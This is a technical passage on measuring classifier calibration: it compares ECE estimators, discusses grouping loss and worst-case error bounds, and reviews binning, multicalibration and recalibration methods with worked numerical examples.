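To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers with a known ECE. They took the predictions of eight kinds of model on 22 binary and 21 multiclass tabular datasets, which gave 176 and 168 classifiers respectively. For each classifier, they trained a separate model, TabICLv2, to predict the real labels from the classifier's probabilities. They treated TabICLv2's output as the true label frequencies, so they could calculate the ECE exactly. They kept the real inputs and predictions in each test set, which had 915 to 10,177 cases, and drew new labels from these frequencies three times.

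In the paper's main text, most estimators fitted on the evaluation data overestimated the absolute error of binary classifiers on 69 to 98 per cent of the draws, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for the versions of V-ECE. The appendix, which the table below uses, instead gives 72 to 98 per cent, with one exception at 41 per cent, and 6 to 27 per cent for V-ECE.

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true ECE | Draws above the true ECE | Total error as a share of total true ECE |
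|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, recommended version | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| V-ECE with a three-parameter curve | 0.84 | 24% | 22% |
| Binned ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| Binned ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |
| Kernel ECE | 2.20 | 97% | 88% |

According to the main text, ordinary binned ECE with equal-mass bins tied with the recommended version of V-ECE, although the appendix does not mark this tie. Their errors differed more in direction than in size. Equal-mass bins usually overestimated the true ECE and V-ECE usually underestimated it, so the true value lay between the two estimates on at least 48 per cent of the draws. The binned estimate took about 0.1 milliseconds per 1,000 predictions and V-ECE about 1.6 seconds.

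The paper is also inconsistent about squared errors in the binary case. In the main text, V-ECE has significantly lower error than the debiased estimator, but the appendix reports no significant difference and gives the debiased estimator a slightly lower average error. The debiased estimator's median estimate was 97 per cent of the true value, so this simple correction may be enough for a two-label problem.

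V-ECE has a clearer advantage when there are more than two labels. It was the most accurate estimator for all three multiclass errors that Berta and colleagues tested, and the next most accurate were versions of V-ECE with weaker maps. The kernel estimator, the only established alternative they included, was too high on nearly every draw. But V-ECE's estimates were typically only about 70 per cent of the true absolute error and about 30 per cent of the true squared error.

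An analyst who only wants to rank classifiers by calibration may prefer a biased estimator, because the order stays the same if the estimator is too high by a similar amount for every model. Within each binary dataset, Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models by estimated and by true absolute error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.73 for smooth ECE and 0.62 for V-ECE.

Berta and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on TabICLv2. Its errors became part of the simulated truth and may have made accuracy vary more irregularly than it really does. Other kinds of models or data may be miscalibrated in other ways. Many of the binary classifiers were already well calibrated (the median true ECE was 0.012), so the binary comparison mostly covers small calibration errors, where every estimator is least accurate. Researchers also compare recalibration methods in this range,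 because recalibrated classifiers usually have small errors.

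## What a low ECE implies about the worst case

Even a perfect estimate of the population ECE would only give an average error. Whether a low average indicates a small worst-case error depends on whether "worst" means the largest level error or the largest pointwise error.

### From the average to the largest level error

The population ECE is an average of the level errors, so it is at most the worst level error. A high ECE therefore proves that some level error is large. If the population ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network equalled the 16.5 per cent they measured, at least one of its confidence values was off by 0.165 or more. If it equalled the 1.3 per cent they measured after temperature scaling, the worst level error was then at least 0.013 but could have been far higher.

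What a low ECE does limit is how common large level errors are. If a share s of all predictions has a level error of t or more, those predictions alone add at least s × t to the ECE, so

s ≤ ECE / t.

By Markov's inequality, if the population ECE is 0.02, at most 10 per cent of predictions can have a level error of 0.2 or more, and at most 4 per cent can have one of 0.5 or more. A classifier can reach these limits. For example, its ECE is exactly 0.02 if it gives confidence 0.9 to 10 per cent of its inputs, is right on only 70 per cent of those, and is calibrated on the rest. The ECE is also about 0.02 if the classifier instead gives confidence 0.99 to 2 per cent of its inputs, is wrong on all of those, and is calibrated on the rest. At a million predictions a day, the second classifier would make 20,000 mistakes with 0.99 confidence.

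Squaring the gaps gives a tighter limit. The fraction of predictions with a level error of t or more is at most (root-mean-square error / t)². If the root-mean-square error is 0.02, at most 1 per cent of predictions can have a level error of 0.2 or more. But neither ECE nor root-mean-square error limits the size of an error that is rare enough. Both limits also require the population values of these measures, which binned estimates can understate.

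Jang and colleagues remarked that better average calibration is consistent with fewer poorly calibrated samples. This is true for level errors, but it is a weaker claim than saying that better average calibration is evidence of fewer such samples. A lower ECE reduces the maximum possible number of large errors, but the actual number can still rise. A classifier with a level error of 0.02 on every prediction has an ECE of 0.02. One with a level error of 0.5 on 1 per cent of its predictions, and none on the rest, has an ECE of 0.005. The second classifier's ECE is three quarters lower, but its worst level error is 25 times as large.

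### When a small ECE does limit the largest level error

A low ECE rules out a large worst-case error only if a large error would have to affect more than a few predictions. The simplest case is a classifier with a limited number of confidence values. If each value accounts for at least a share w of the predictions, the worst level error is at most ECE / w. With ten equally common values and an ECE of 0.02, no level error exceeds 0.2.

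If confidence varies continuously, the share of any single value is zero, so we need two assumptions instead. The first is that the signed level error, r(p) = p − c(p), changes by at most L times any change in confidence. The second is that the density of the confidence values is at least m everywhere from 0 to 1, so every interval of width d contains at least a share m × d of the predictions. The following bound is our own calculation. Let M be the worst level error and p* the confidence where it occurs, and suppose that M is at most L.

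1. At a distance d from p*, the level error is still at least M − Ld. It therefore cannot reach zero until d = M/L, which is at most 1.
2. If p* is at either end of the scale, the area under this sloping line is a right-angled triangle with height M and base M/L, so it is M²/(2L). If p* lies further in, the area is at least as large, because the part gained beside the peak is taller than any part cut off at the far end.
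3. ECE is the area under the level error, weighted by a density of at least m. It is therefore at least mM²/(2L).

Solving for M gives

M ≤ √(2L × ECE / m).

With L = 1, m = 0.5 and ECE = 0.02, the worst level error is at most about 0.28, which is 14 times the ECE. Ordinary overconfidence can reach this limit. Suppose a classifier is calibrated up to a confidence of 0.72, but its accuracy stays at 72 per cent at every higher confidence. If the density above 0.72 is 0.5, its ECE is 0.02 and its level error at confidence 1 is 0.28.

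Because the limit on M depends on the square root of the ECE, halving the ECE lowers the limit by only 29 per cent. Guaranteeing a worst level error of at most 0.05 with the same L and m would require an ECE of about 0.0006, far below the errors that Roelofs and colleagues' test could detect with 10,000 predictions.

Real confidence values are unlikely to have a density of 0.5 across the whole scale. A two-label classifier never gives a confidence below 0.5, but the same argument works on the range from 0.5 to 1 as long as M is at most L/2. A bigger problem is that accurate networks give most inputs a confidence close to 1, which leaves few predictions elsewhere. Suppose 95 per cent of a two-label classifier's predictions are spread evenly above 0.933 and the other 5 per cent evenly between 0.5 and 0.933. The density in the lower part is then about 0.12, and with L = 1 and an ECE of 0.01,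 the bound on the level error is 0.42.

The same classifier has a density of about 14 near the top of the scale, so by the same argument its level error at confidence 1 can be at most about 0.04. A low ECE therefore limits the error most tightly at the confidence values that the classifier uses most. For an accurate network those are the high values, where an unexpected mistake is likely to do the most harm. The limit is much looser for predictions with middling confidence.

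L is harder to justify than m. Plotting the confidence values shows where they are sparse and requires no labels, but L describes the unknown level accuracy. In Chatterjee and Barber's example of rapidly alternating accuracy, L is at least 800 and the bound is useless. Nobody expects a real network to behave like that, but a finite set of labels cannot exclude it.

### Calibration error and grouping loss

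Smoothness in the confidence does nothing for the pointwise error, because inputs with exactly the same confidence can have different true confidence. The pointwise error has two parts:

p − η(x) = [p − c(p)] + [c(p) − η(x)].

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. Among inputs that share a confidence value, the first bracket is constant and the second averages zero, because c(p) is the average of η(x) over those inputs. The cross term therefore disappears on average, and

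E[(p − η)²] = E[(p − c(p))²] + E[Var(η | p)].

The first term on the right is the squared population ECE, also known as the calibration loss. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true confidence among inputs that receive the same confidence. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) credits Kull and Flach (2015) with a version of this split that holds for every strictly proper loss. Adding the irreducible loss, E[η(1 − η)], to these two terms gives the expected Brier score of the confidence as a forecast of whether the prediction is correct. For the email filter that gives every message a confidence of 0.8, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.04 and the irreducible loss is 0.12.

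A recalibration map that takes only the confidence as input can remove the first term but not the second. If the map is one-to-one, the same inputs share a confidence value before and after, so the variance within each group stays the same. If the map merges several values into one, as histogram binning does, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the grouping loss rises by the variance of the level accuracy among the merged values, so it never falls.

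Temperature scaling is a one-to-one map of the confidence when there are two labels. With more labels, the new confidence also depends on the other probabilities, so temperature scaling can separate inputs that had the same confidence and slightly raise or lower the grouping loss. A method designed to lower the grouping loss needs more information about the input, such as the groups that ReCal forms.

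The split also gives some reason to minimise a calibration error. Under a one-to-one map, the grouping loss is fixed, so any reduction in the squared ECE reduces the mean squared pointwise error by the same amount. The worst pointwise error need not fall, however. Suppose a classifier gives one group of inputs a confidence of 0.75, and its predictions are certain to be right for 90 per cent of the group and have a 50 per cent chance of being right for the rest. The level accuracy is 0.95, so the level error is 0.20, while the worst pointwise error is 0.25. Recalibrating the group to 0.95 removes the level error but raises the worst pointwise error to 0.45.

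Calibration prevents large pointwise errors from being common only when confidence is close to 1. If predictions with confidence 0.99 are right 99 per cent of the time, at most 2 per cent of them can have a true confidence of 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull the average below 0.99. At a calibrated confidence of 0.8, the limit rises to 40 per cent.

### Grouping loss measured in real networks

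The grouping loss depends on η(x), so ordinary labels are only enough to measure part of it, and doing so requires finding groups of inputs with the same confidence but different accuracy. Suppose predictions with confidence 0.7 fall into two equally large regions, with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8. The variance between the regions is 0.01, which is a lower bound on the grouping loss for these predictions because any variation within a region adds to it.

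Perez-Lebel and colleagues turned this into an estimator. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence, then used a decision tree to split each bin into regions based on the features the network computes just before its output. They fitted the tree on half of the images and measured each region's accuracy on the other half, so that they would not mistake chance patterns for real differences.

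Noise makes regions look more different than they are, so the estimator subtracts the expected contribution of noise, much as the debiased estimator of squared ECE does. With 30 test images in each of the two regions above, this lowers the estimate from 0.01 to 0.0067. Binning also creates variance by pooling different confidence values, and the estimator subtracts that too. For a calibrated classifier with 15 equal-width bins, this second subtraction is at most 0.0011.

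They tested 27 image networks trained on ImageNet, and BART, a language model that judged whether a question belonged to a given topic. The image tests included photographs with simulated snow and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives some of the estimates before and after isotonic regression.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss, before → after | Lower bound on grouping loss, before → after |
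|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-R | 34.8% | 0.029 → 0.000 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 → 0.000 | 0.044 → 0.043 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet-R | 12.6% | 0.063 → 0.000 | 0.003 → 0.003 |
| ConvNeXt Large, snow | 43.8% | 0.002 → 0.000 | 0.030 → 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ordinary ImageNet | 84.1% | 0.015 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 88.2% | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
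| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

Recalibration removed nearly all of the calibration loss, so the network looks almost perfect by any calibration measure, but the grouping loss stayed about the same. For ConvNeXt Large on ImageNet-R, a grouping loss of 0.060 means that the root-mean-square pointwise error, and therefore the worst pointwise error, is at least 0.24. (The bound is 0.17 if the estimate adds up the squared differences for both "right" and "wrong", as the general formula for the Brier score does.)

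The estimates on ordinary ImageNet are close to zero for every network, and some are slightly negative, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. A lower bound near zero may mean that the true confidence hardly varies, or that the tree failed to separate the groups where it does. AlexNet's low figure has the same two explanations. In the fixed world, where nothing visible marks the mistakes, this estimator would also return about zero. These estimates therefore don't show that ECE is a safe guide whenever the test data resemble the training data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues accept that their bound can be loose and that an upper bound would be needed to show that a model's true confidence varies little.

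In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the same estimator to two language models, LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models for people's birth years, the founders of companies and the composers of songs, and obtained confidence scores in two ways. The lower bounds ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0955. Some calibration losses in the same table are above 1, which is possible only if the squared errors are summed over both outcomes. The highest bound is therefore probably about 0.048, half the reported value, on the scale of a single squared difference.

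Chen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on birth years, with confidence based on how well repeated answers agreed. The calibration curve was close to the diagonal, and the bound on the grouping loss was only 0.0021, one of their lowest estimates. Yet when they split the people by nationality, the confidence scores were satisfactory for Americans and French people but badly wrong for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. The grouping loss is itself an average, so a small group with large errors hardly changes it.

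Grouping loss can also lead people who act on the confidence to make worse decisions. Suppose a user of the email filter gains 0.25 by acting on a correct prediction and loses 0.75 by acting on a wrong one, so acting is worthwhile only when the true confidence is above 0.75. If the filter gives every message a confidence of 0.8, the user acts on all of them and gains 0.05 per message on average. Acting only on messages from the known advertisers would gain 0.125, averaged over all messages, so the user loses 0.075 per message by relying on the stated confidence. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) derive lower and upper limits on this loss from the level accuracy, the grouping loss and the threshold alone. Here the limits are 0.030 and 0.078.

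They then tested how well such estimates predict real improvements, using six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets. After recalibrating each model, they measured how much its decisions improved with further training or with an added model that also used the input. The estimate based on grouping loss explained about half of the variation in these gains, while ECE and MCE explained at most a tenth. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ECE, which has the same value at every decision threshold, because the grouping-loss estimate takes the threshold into account. Even so, ECE gave almost no indication of how much error remained after recalibration.

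### When ECE favours the classifier with larger errors

An inaccurate surrogate can still be useful if it ranks the candidates correctly, but ECE does not always do so. For example, it wrongly ranks the email filter that gives every message 0.8 above a second filter that makes the same predictions with different confidences. The second filter gives 0.95 to messages from known advertisers, where it is always right, and 0.65 to the others, where it is right 60 per cent of the time.

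| Confidence given | ECE | Worst level error | Worst pointwise error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every message | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.1600 |
| 0.95 or 0.65, depending on the sender | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1225 |

Anyone who minimises ECE, or who cares only about level errors, would choose the first filter, although its pointwise error is four times that of the second on every message. The second filter has the better Brier score because that score includes the grouping loss, which falls from 0.04 to 0, while the calibration loss rises by only 0.0025.

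The first filter could not have matched the second by adjusting its confidence. If a filter assigns the same confidence to inputs whose true confidence ranges from a to b, no choice of that value can bring the worst pointwise error below (b − a)/2. Here that limit is 0.2, which the first filter already achieves. The second filter does better only because it distinguishes between senders. This kind of reversal is therefore a risk mainly for methods that choose among ways of grouping inputs, and for anyone who uses ECE to compare networks.

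Two of the image networks may be an example. On ImageNet-R, before recalibration, ConvNeXt Tiny had a lower calibration loss than EfficientNet-B0 (0.017 against 0.028), but a higher total when the lower bound on each network's grouping loss was added (0.053 against 0.043). The true order is uncertain because the bounds may be loose by different amounts. After recalibration, both networks had a calibration loss of 0.000, but the lower bounds on their grouping loss were still 0.039 for ConvNeXt Tiny and 0.018 for EfficientNet-B0.

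The Brier score would not fully solve the problem, because it ranks classifiers that make the same predictions by their mean squared pointwise error, which is still an average. A third email filter might give the true confidence on 99 per cent of messages and be off by 0.5 on the rest. Its Brier score would be 0.1225, the same as the second filter's, but its worst pointwise error would be ten times as large.

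## Methods that bound large errors directly

Ordinary labels can give a useful upper bound on the worst level error, unlike the worst pointwise error, as long as the classifier gives only a few distinct confidence values, each to many inputs. Several recalibration methods work this way.

### Histogram binning with a guarantee for every bin

Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin, goes back to a 2001 proposal by Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan. They gave every bin the same number of calibration predictions. With B bins, the recalibrated classifier has at most B confidence values. The level error at each value is the difference between the measured accuracy of the bin and its true accuracy, which is due only to chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits such differences. With m independent labels in a bin, the probability that the measured accuracy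 is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2mε²).

For 1,000 labels and ε = 0.057, this is about 0.3 per cent. The probability that at least one of 15 bins is off by that much is at most 15 times as high (the union bound), or just under 5 per cent. With 95 per cent probability, therefore, all 15 confidence values are within about 0.057 of the true accuracy. In general, for B bins and a failure probability of α,

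ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2m) ).

This limits the worst level error, and therefore the population ECE too. It requires no assumption about how accuracy changes with confidence.

The calculation treats the bin boundaries as fixed in advance, but the method chooses them from the same data. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that this reuse of data makes little difference. Given the boundaries, the predictions strictly between two of them behave like independent draws from that range, so the calculation only needs to leave out the predictions that define the boundaries. In the example, this reduces m from 1,000 to 999.

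An earlier analysis set aside separate data for the bin boundaries. With ten bins, it required about 17,500 labels to guarantee, with 90 per cent probability, a level error of at most 0.1 on a randomly chosen new prediction. Gupta and Ramdas reduced this to 1,500 labels, or 2,900 for a guarantee that covers all ten bins at once. On a dataset of credit defaults, 500 labels were enough in practice for the weaker guarantee.

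### The cost in data and resolution

Limiting the error to 0.01 in each of 15 bins would take about 32,000 labels per bin, or 480,000 in all. Lowering the failure probability takes far fewer additional labels. With the number of labels fixed, going from 5 to 1 per cent raises ε only from 0.057 to 0.063.

Binning also reduces resolution. If a bin pools predictions whose level accuracy ranges evenly from 0.90 to 0.98, they all receive a confidence of about 0.94. A user who acts only above 0.95 will then ignore the whole bin, although three eighths of its predictions have a level accuracy above 0.95. More bins would separate these predictions but leave fewer labels in each bin. For a 90 per cent guarantee, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins with 1,000 labels (limiting the error to 0.12), 10 with 5,000 (0.08) and 22 with 20,000 (0.06).

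These suggestions are a compromise, because using fewer bins always tightens the bound. If all 15,000 labels went into a single bin, ε would fall to 0.011, but every prediction would receive the same confidence, the classifier's overall accuracy. A small worst level error is therefore no better than a small ECE at showing that confidence is informative. Anyone minimising either one also needs a measure that rewards separating correct predictions from incorrect ones, such as the Brier score.

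### Why the guarantee needs bins

Continuous recalibration maps such as Platt scaling cannot guarantee a low ECE for every distribution. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a similar result for the level error of a new prediction. A one-to-one map changes the confidence values but keeps the same inputs grouped together. If its level error were at most ε with probability 1 − α for every distribution, then the new confidence plus or minus ε would be a valid interval for the accuracy at each original value. By an argument like Barber's, such intervals must have an average width of at least 0.5 − α for some distributions. With α = 0.1, ε must therefore be at least 0.2, however large the calibration set. Gupta and colleagues recommend a form of binning as the last step of any recalibration for this reason.

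These methods' guarantees assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If only the mix of inputs changes, and the ratio of new to old frequency is known for each input, weighting the calibration labels by that ratio restores a guarantee. The error bound then grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights, so a large shift can make the bound useless.

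### An interval for each prediction

Hoeffding's inequality allows for an accuracy of one half, where outcomes vary most, so its bound is looser than necessary for accurate classifiers. If a bin's measured accuracy is 0.99, a limit of 0.057 allows a true accuracy as low as 0.933, which means nearly seven times as many mistakes as the stated confidence implies.

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. This interval contains every accuracy under which the observed number of correct predictions would not be surprisingly high or low. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Here it means that, with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set, the intervals of all the bins contain the true accuracies. If there are 15 bins and the overall failure probability is 5 per cent,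 the interval for a bin with 990 correct predictions out of 1,000 runs from about 0.977 to 0.997.

Park and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a 101-layer ResNet, 20 bins, 20,000 calibration labels and a failure probability of 1 per cent. The intervals contained the accuracy measured on test images in every bin. Plain histogram binning had an estimated ECE of 0.99 per cent, but the intervals allowed any value from 0 to 3.76 per cent.

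The difference matters when a system acts on the confidence. In another experiment, a fast network answered when it was confident enough and otherwise passed the image to a slow network with an error rate of 22.3 per cent. Park and colleagues wanted the combined system to add at most 2 percentage points to that rate. Setting the threshold from plain observed frequencies gave a combined error of 24.5 per cent, just over the limit. Using the ends of the intervals instead gave 23.3 per cent, with about a third less computation than the slow network alone.

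They describe these as guarantees for individual predictions, but they use "true confidence", the quantity inside the interval, to mean the accuracy of the bin. Every prediction in a bin receives the same interval, and η(x) can lie far outside it. In *Confidence Calibration Using Logits Transformations*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2021) contrast this method, which gives inputs in the same bin the same confidence, with their own, which can give each input a different one. Insup Lee co-wrote both papers and the original proposal to minimise ECE. Lee was working on limits for the level error in the same year as the proposal, which makes it more likely that the proposal's "impossible to quantify" referred to the pointwise error.

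### Scaling-binning

Histogram binning needs many labels because it estimates every confidence value separately. The scaling-binning method of Kumar and colleagues shares information between bins. It splits the calibration set into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a smooth curve from the original confidence to accuracy, as in Platt scaling.
2. On the second part, choose B bins that each contain the same number of fitted values.
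3. On the third part, average the fitted values in each bin, and give this average to every new prediction in the bin.

Scaling-binning averages fitted values, which vary much less within a bin than the 0-or-1 labels that histogram binning averages. In a bin of 100 predictions with an accuracy of 0.8, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, so their average has a standard error of 0.04. If the fitted values are spread evenly from 0.78 to 0.82, their standard deviation is about 0.012 and the standard error of their average is about 0.0012.

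Histogram binning with B bins needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε² to reach a root-mean-square calibration error of about ε. Scaling-binning needs a number proportional to B + 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 bins and ε = 0.02, these expressions equal 250,000 and 2,600, but the constants differ, so their ratio is only a rough guide to how many fewer labels scaling-binning needs. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated each class of a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 images and 100 bins per class, and scaling-binning gave a 35 per cent lower class-wise error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, its top-label error was five times lower.

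The guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, it bounds the squared error only by twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². This is uninformative if every curve in the family fits badly, and Gupta and Ramdas note that for some distributions, any family of one-to-one curves has this problem. Second, the guarantee concerns an average. If B values are equally common and the root-mean-square error is E, the worst level error can be as high as E√B. For E = 0.02, this is 0.08 with 15 values and 0.20 with 100.

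Scaling-binning outputs finitely many values, so each can be checked on a further set of labels with Hoeffding's inequality or Clopper–Pearson intervals. This check needs as many labels per value as histogram binning does, so scaling-binning reduces the data needed to fit the confidence values but not the data needed to verify them.

### Why not minimise the estimated MCE?

Choosing the recalibration map with the lowest MCE on the calibration set can be an unreliable way to minimise the largest error at any confidence level, because the largest measured gap often comes from the bin with the fewest predictions, where chance has the most effect.

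Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has fourteen bins of 1,000 predictions each and a fifteenth bin of 10 predictions with confidence 0.8. In the large bins, accuracy rarely differs from confidence by more than 0.04. In the small bin, accuracy can only be a multiple of 0.1, and it differs from 0.8 in 70 per cent of samples. The estimated MCE is then at least 0.1, and 10 of the 14,010 predictions determine it. With the same 95 per cent guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality places the small bin's true accuracy only within 0.57 of its measured accuracy. The limits of Gupta and colleagues also depend on the smallest bin, which is one reason to prefer bins with equal numbers of predictions.

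Minimising this noisy maximum can damage a good classifier. For example, a calibrated two-label classifier might give confidence 0.9 to 1,000 predictions and 0.6 to 10 others. If 900 of the 1,000 are right but only 3 of the 10, the estimated MCE is 0.30. The chance of 3 or fewer of the 10 being right is about 5 per cent. Temperature scaling with T ≈ 3.15 lowers the estimated MCE to 0.23, where the gaps in the two bins are equal. But it also lowers the confidence of the 1,000 predictions from 0.90 to 0.67, which raises the true worst level error from 0 to 0.23. Log loss and ECE would give the ten predictions about 1 per cent of the weight.

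With histogram binning, a more flexible map, the estimated MCE on the calibration set is 0 for any number of bins, even with one prediction in each, so it can't help choose the number of bins. A better objective would add a margin for chance to each gap, as the per-bin guarantees do, but it would favour a single bin unless something else rewarded resolution.

### Multicalibration

All these methods group inputs by confidence alone, so they do nothing about errors that cancel among inputs with the same confidence. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness, also requires calibration within many groups, which may overlap. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, define it for predictors with finitely many outputs. Let Z be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong,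 and let b(X) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Multicalibration with error ε requires, for every group in a chosen collection,

Σₚ P(p(X) = p) × | E[ b(X)(p − Z) | p(X) = p ] | ≤ ε.

If the only group is the whole population, the sum is the population ECE. The email filter that gives every message 0.8 has an ECE of 0, but its sum for known advertisers is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The original algorithm looks for a group and a confidence value where the predictions are off on average, corrects the confidence of those predictions, and repeats. Raising the filter's confidence for known advertisers to 1.0 lowers its Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Lowering its confidence for unknown senders to 0.6 lowers the score by another 0.02 and removes the rest of the grouping loss. Each correction of a sizeable error improves the score by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

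The method needs groups that one can recognise without the labels, and enough labels in each. A Hoeffding guarantee of 0.057 for every combination of 10 groups and 15 confidence values would take about 1,340 labels per combination, or some 200,000 if the groups do not overlap. The definition above is less demanding because it weights errors by how common they are. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 10 per cent of inputs can still have an average error of 0.1, and a group that makes up 1 per cent has no protection. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, the number of labels that standard algorithms need grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, and the best possible rate is about 1/ε³.

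Most of these algorithms round the predictions to a fixed set of values at every step. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyse a newer approach that trains a model at each step, with the previous prediction as an extra input, and rounds only once, at the end. They prove that this rounding is necessary in general, because without it the calibration error can be arbitrarily large.

Whether multicalibration beats ordinary recalibration in practice depends on the data and the initial model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave lower multicalibration error on some benchmarks than holding back data for a separate multicalibration step. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that such a step generally lowered the error further, except on one dataset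 where the uncorrected model already did well.

In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression alone lowered a multicalibration measure from 0.047 to 0.032 on US census survey data. Platt scaling raised it to 0.41, but it also made ordinary calibration much worse, so it fit the data poorly overall rather than failing only for specific groups.

In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), the proposed method lowered the multicalibration error from 0.0060 to 0.0045 with fully labelled data, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.0090 and Platt scaling to 0.0100. When the recalibration step had only positive and unlabelled examples, Platt scaling had a slightly lower multicalibration error than the proposed method (0.0049 against 0.0051) and a much lower ECE (0.006 against 0.017). All these multicalibration errors are at most 0.01, so the choice of method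 made little practical difference in that test.

Even perfect multicalibration limits only averages within the chosen groups. In the fixed world, where nothing visible distinguishes the mistakes, a constant confidence of 0.7 is multicalibrated for every large group that could be defined from the inputs, yet the worst pointwise error is 0.7. Adding smaller groups brings multicalibration closer to limiting the error at each input, and it would do exactly that if every input were its own group. But each group would then contain at most one label, and Barber's theorem would again rule out a useful guarantee.

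## How recalibration methods use ECE

Part of Jang and colleagues' case for ECE was that other researchers minimise it. Researchers who work on recalibration do use ECE, but in four different ways:

1. to report how well a method worked
2. to choose between several fitted maps, or to decide when to stop fitting
3. to search for the parameter value, such as a temperature, with the lowest ECE
4. to adjust parameters by gradient descent on a smoothed version of ECE.

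Recalibration methods use ECE to set their parameters only when they minimise it by search or gradient descent. Guo and colleagues did not minimise ECE in either way, and log loss is still the standard choice for fitting.

### Stopping and searching with ECE

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tried using ECE to decide when to stop training. From each training run, they took the network at the points where it had the best ECE, the best log loss and the best accuracy on held-out images. For networks trained on log loss, stopping at the best ECE lowered the ECE on test images, but the networks made significantly more mistakes.

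Temperature scaling can lower ECE without reducing accuracy because it leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on held-out images instead of the lowest log loss. This needs no gradients, because one can compute the ECE for each temperature in a list and keep the temperature with the lowest value.

ECE and log loss can favour very different temperatures. Suppose a two-label classifier gives confidence 0.70 to 700 of 1,000 calibration images and is right on 70 per cent of them. It gives 0.99 to the other 300 but is right on only 90 per cent of them.

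| Temperature | Confidence where accuracy is 0.70 | Confidence where accuracy is 0.90 | ECE | Worst level error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (lowest ECE) | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| 1.73 (lowest log loss) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.066 | 0.08 |
| 2.09 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.070 | 0.10 |

No single temperature calibrates both groups of images. Raising the temperature above 1 adds more calibration error to the larger group than it removes from the smaller one, so minimising ECE leaves the temperature at 1. The classifier still makes ten times as many mistakes at 0.99 as its confidence implies. Minimising log loss gives a higher temperature because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, but this makes the classifier underconfident on the other 700 images.

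A search is practical only for a few parameters. If each parameter has 50 values to try, two parameters give 2,500 combinations and five give more than 300 million.

### ReCal

ReCal, the method for which Jang, Lee and Weimer proposed minimising ECE, relies on transformations that remove information from an input without changing its correct label. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after one shrinks or darkens it, but the dog is harder to recognise. A well-calibrated network should then keep its prediction and become less confident. Jang and colleagues expected images that depart from this pattern to need a different correction. Their procedure has five steps:

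1. Create a pool of transformations, such as 20 zoom-out factors between 0.1 and 0.9. Run the network on the calibration images and their transformed copies, and store the logits.
2. Pick a transformation at random. Sort the images into four groups by whether the prediction changed and whether the confidence rose.
3. Fit a temperature to each group by ordinary temperature scaling.
4. Shrink each temperature towards 1. If a group contains a share w of the calibration images, its temperature becomes (1 − w) × 1 + w × (fitted temperature).
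5. Divide the logits by these temperatures and return to step 2. Stop when ECE changes by less than a set amount between rounds, or after a maximum number of rounds.

A new image later goes through the same sequence of transformations and temperatures.

The shrinkage protects against overfitting in small groups. In a test of the grouping, one group had only 3 of 25,000 images. The shrinkage also makes each round's correction weak, so larger corrections have to build up over many rounds. If a group has 9 per cent of the images and a fitted temperature of 1.5, its temperature for that round is 1.045.

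ReCal sets its temperatures using log loss and uses ECE only to determine when to stop. It stops when ECE settles, which is not necessarily at its lowest value. Jang and colleagues wrote that they aimed to minimise ECE, but their algorithm does not do so directly.

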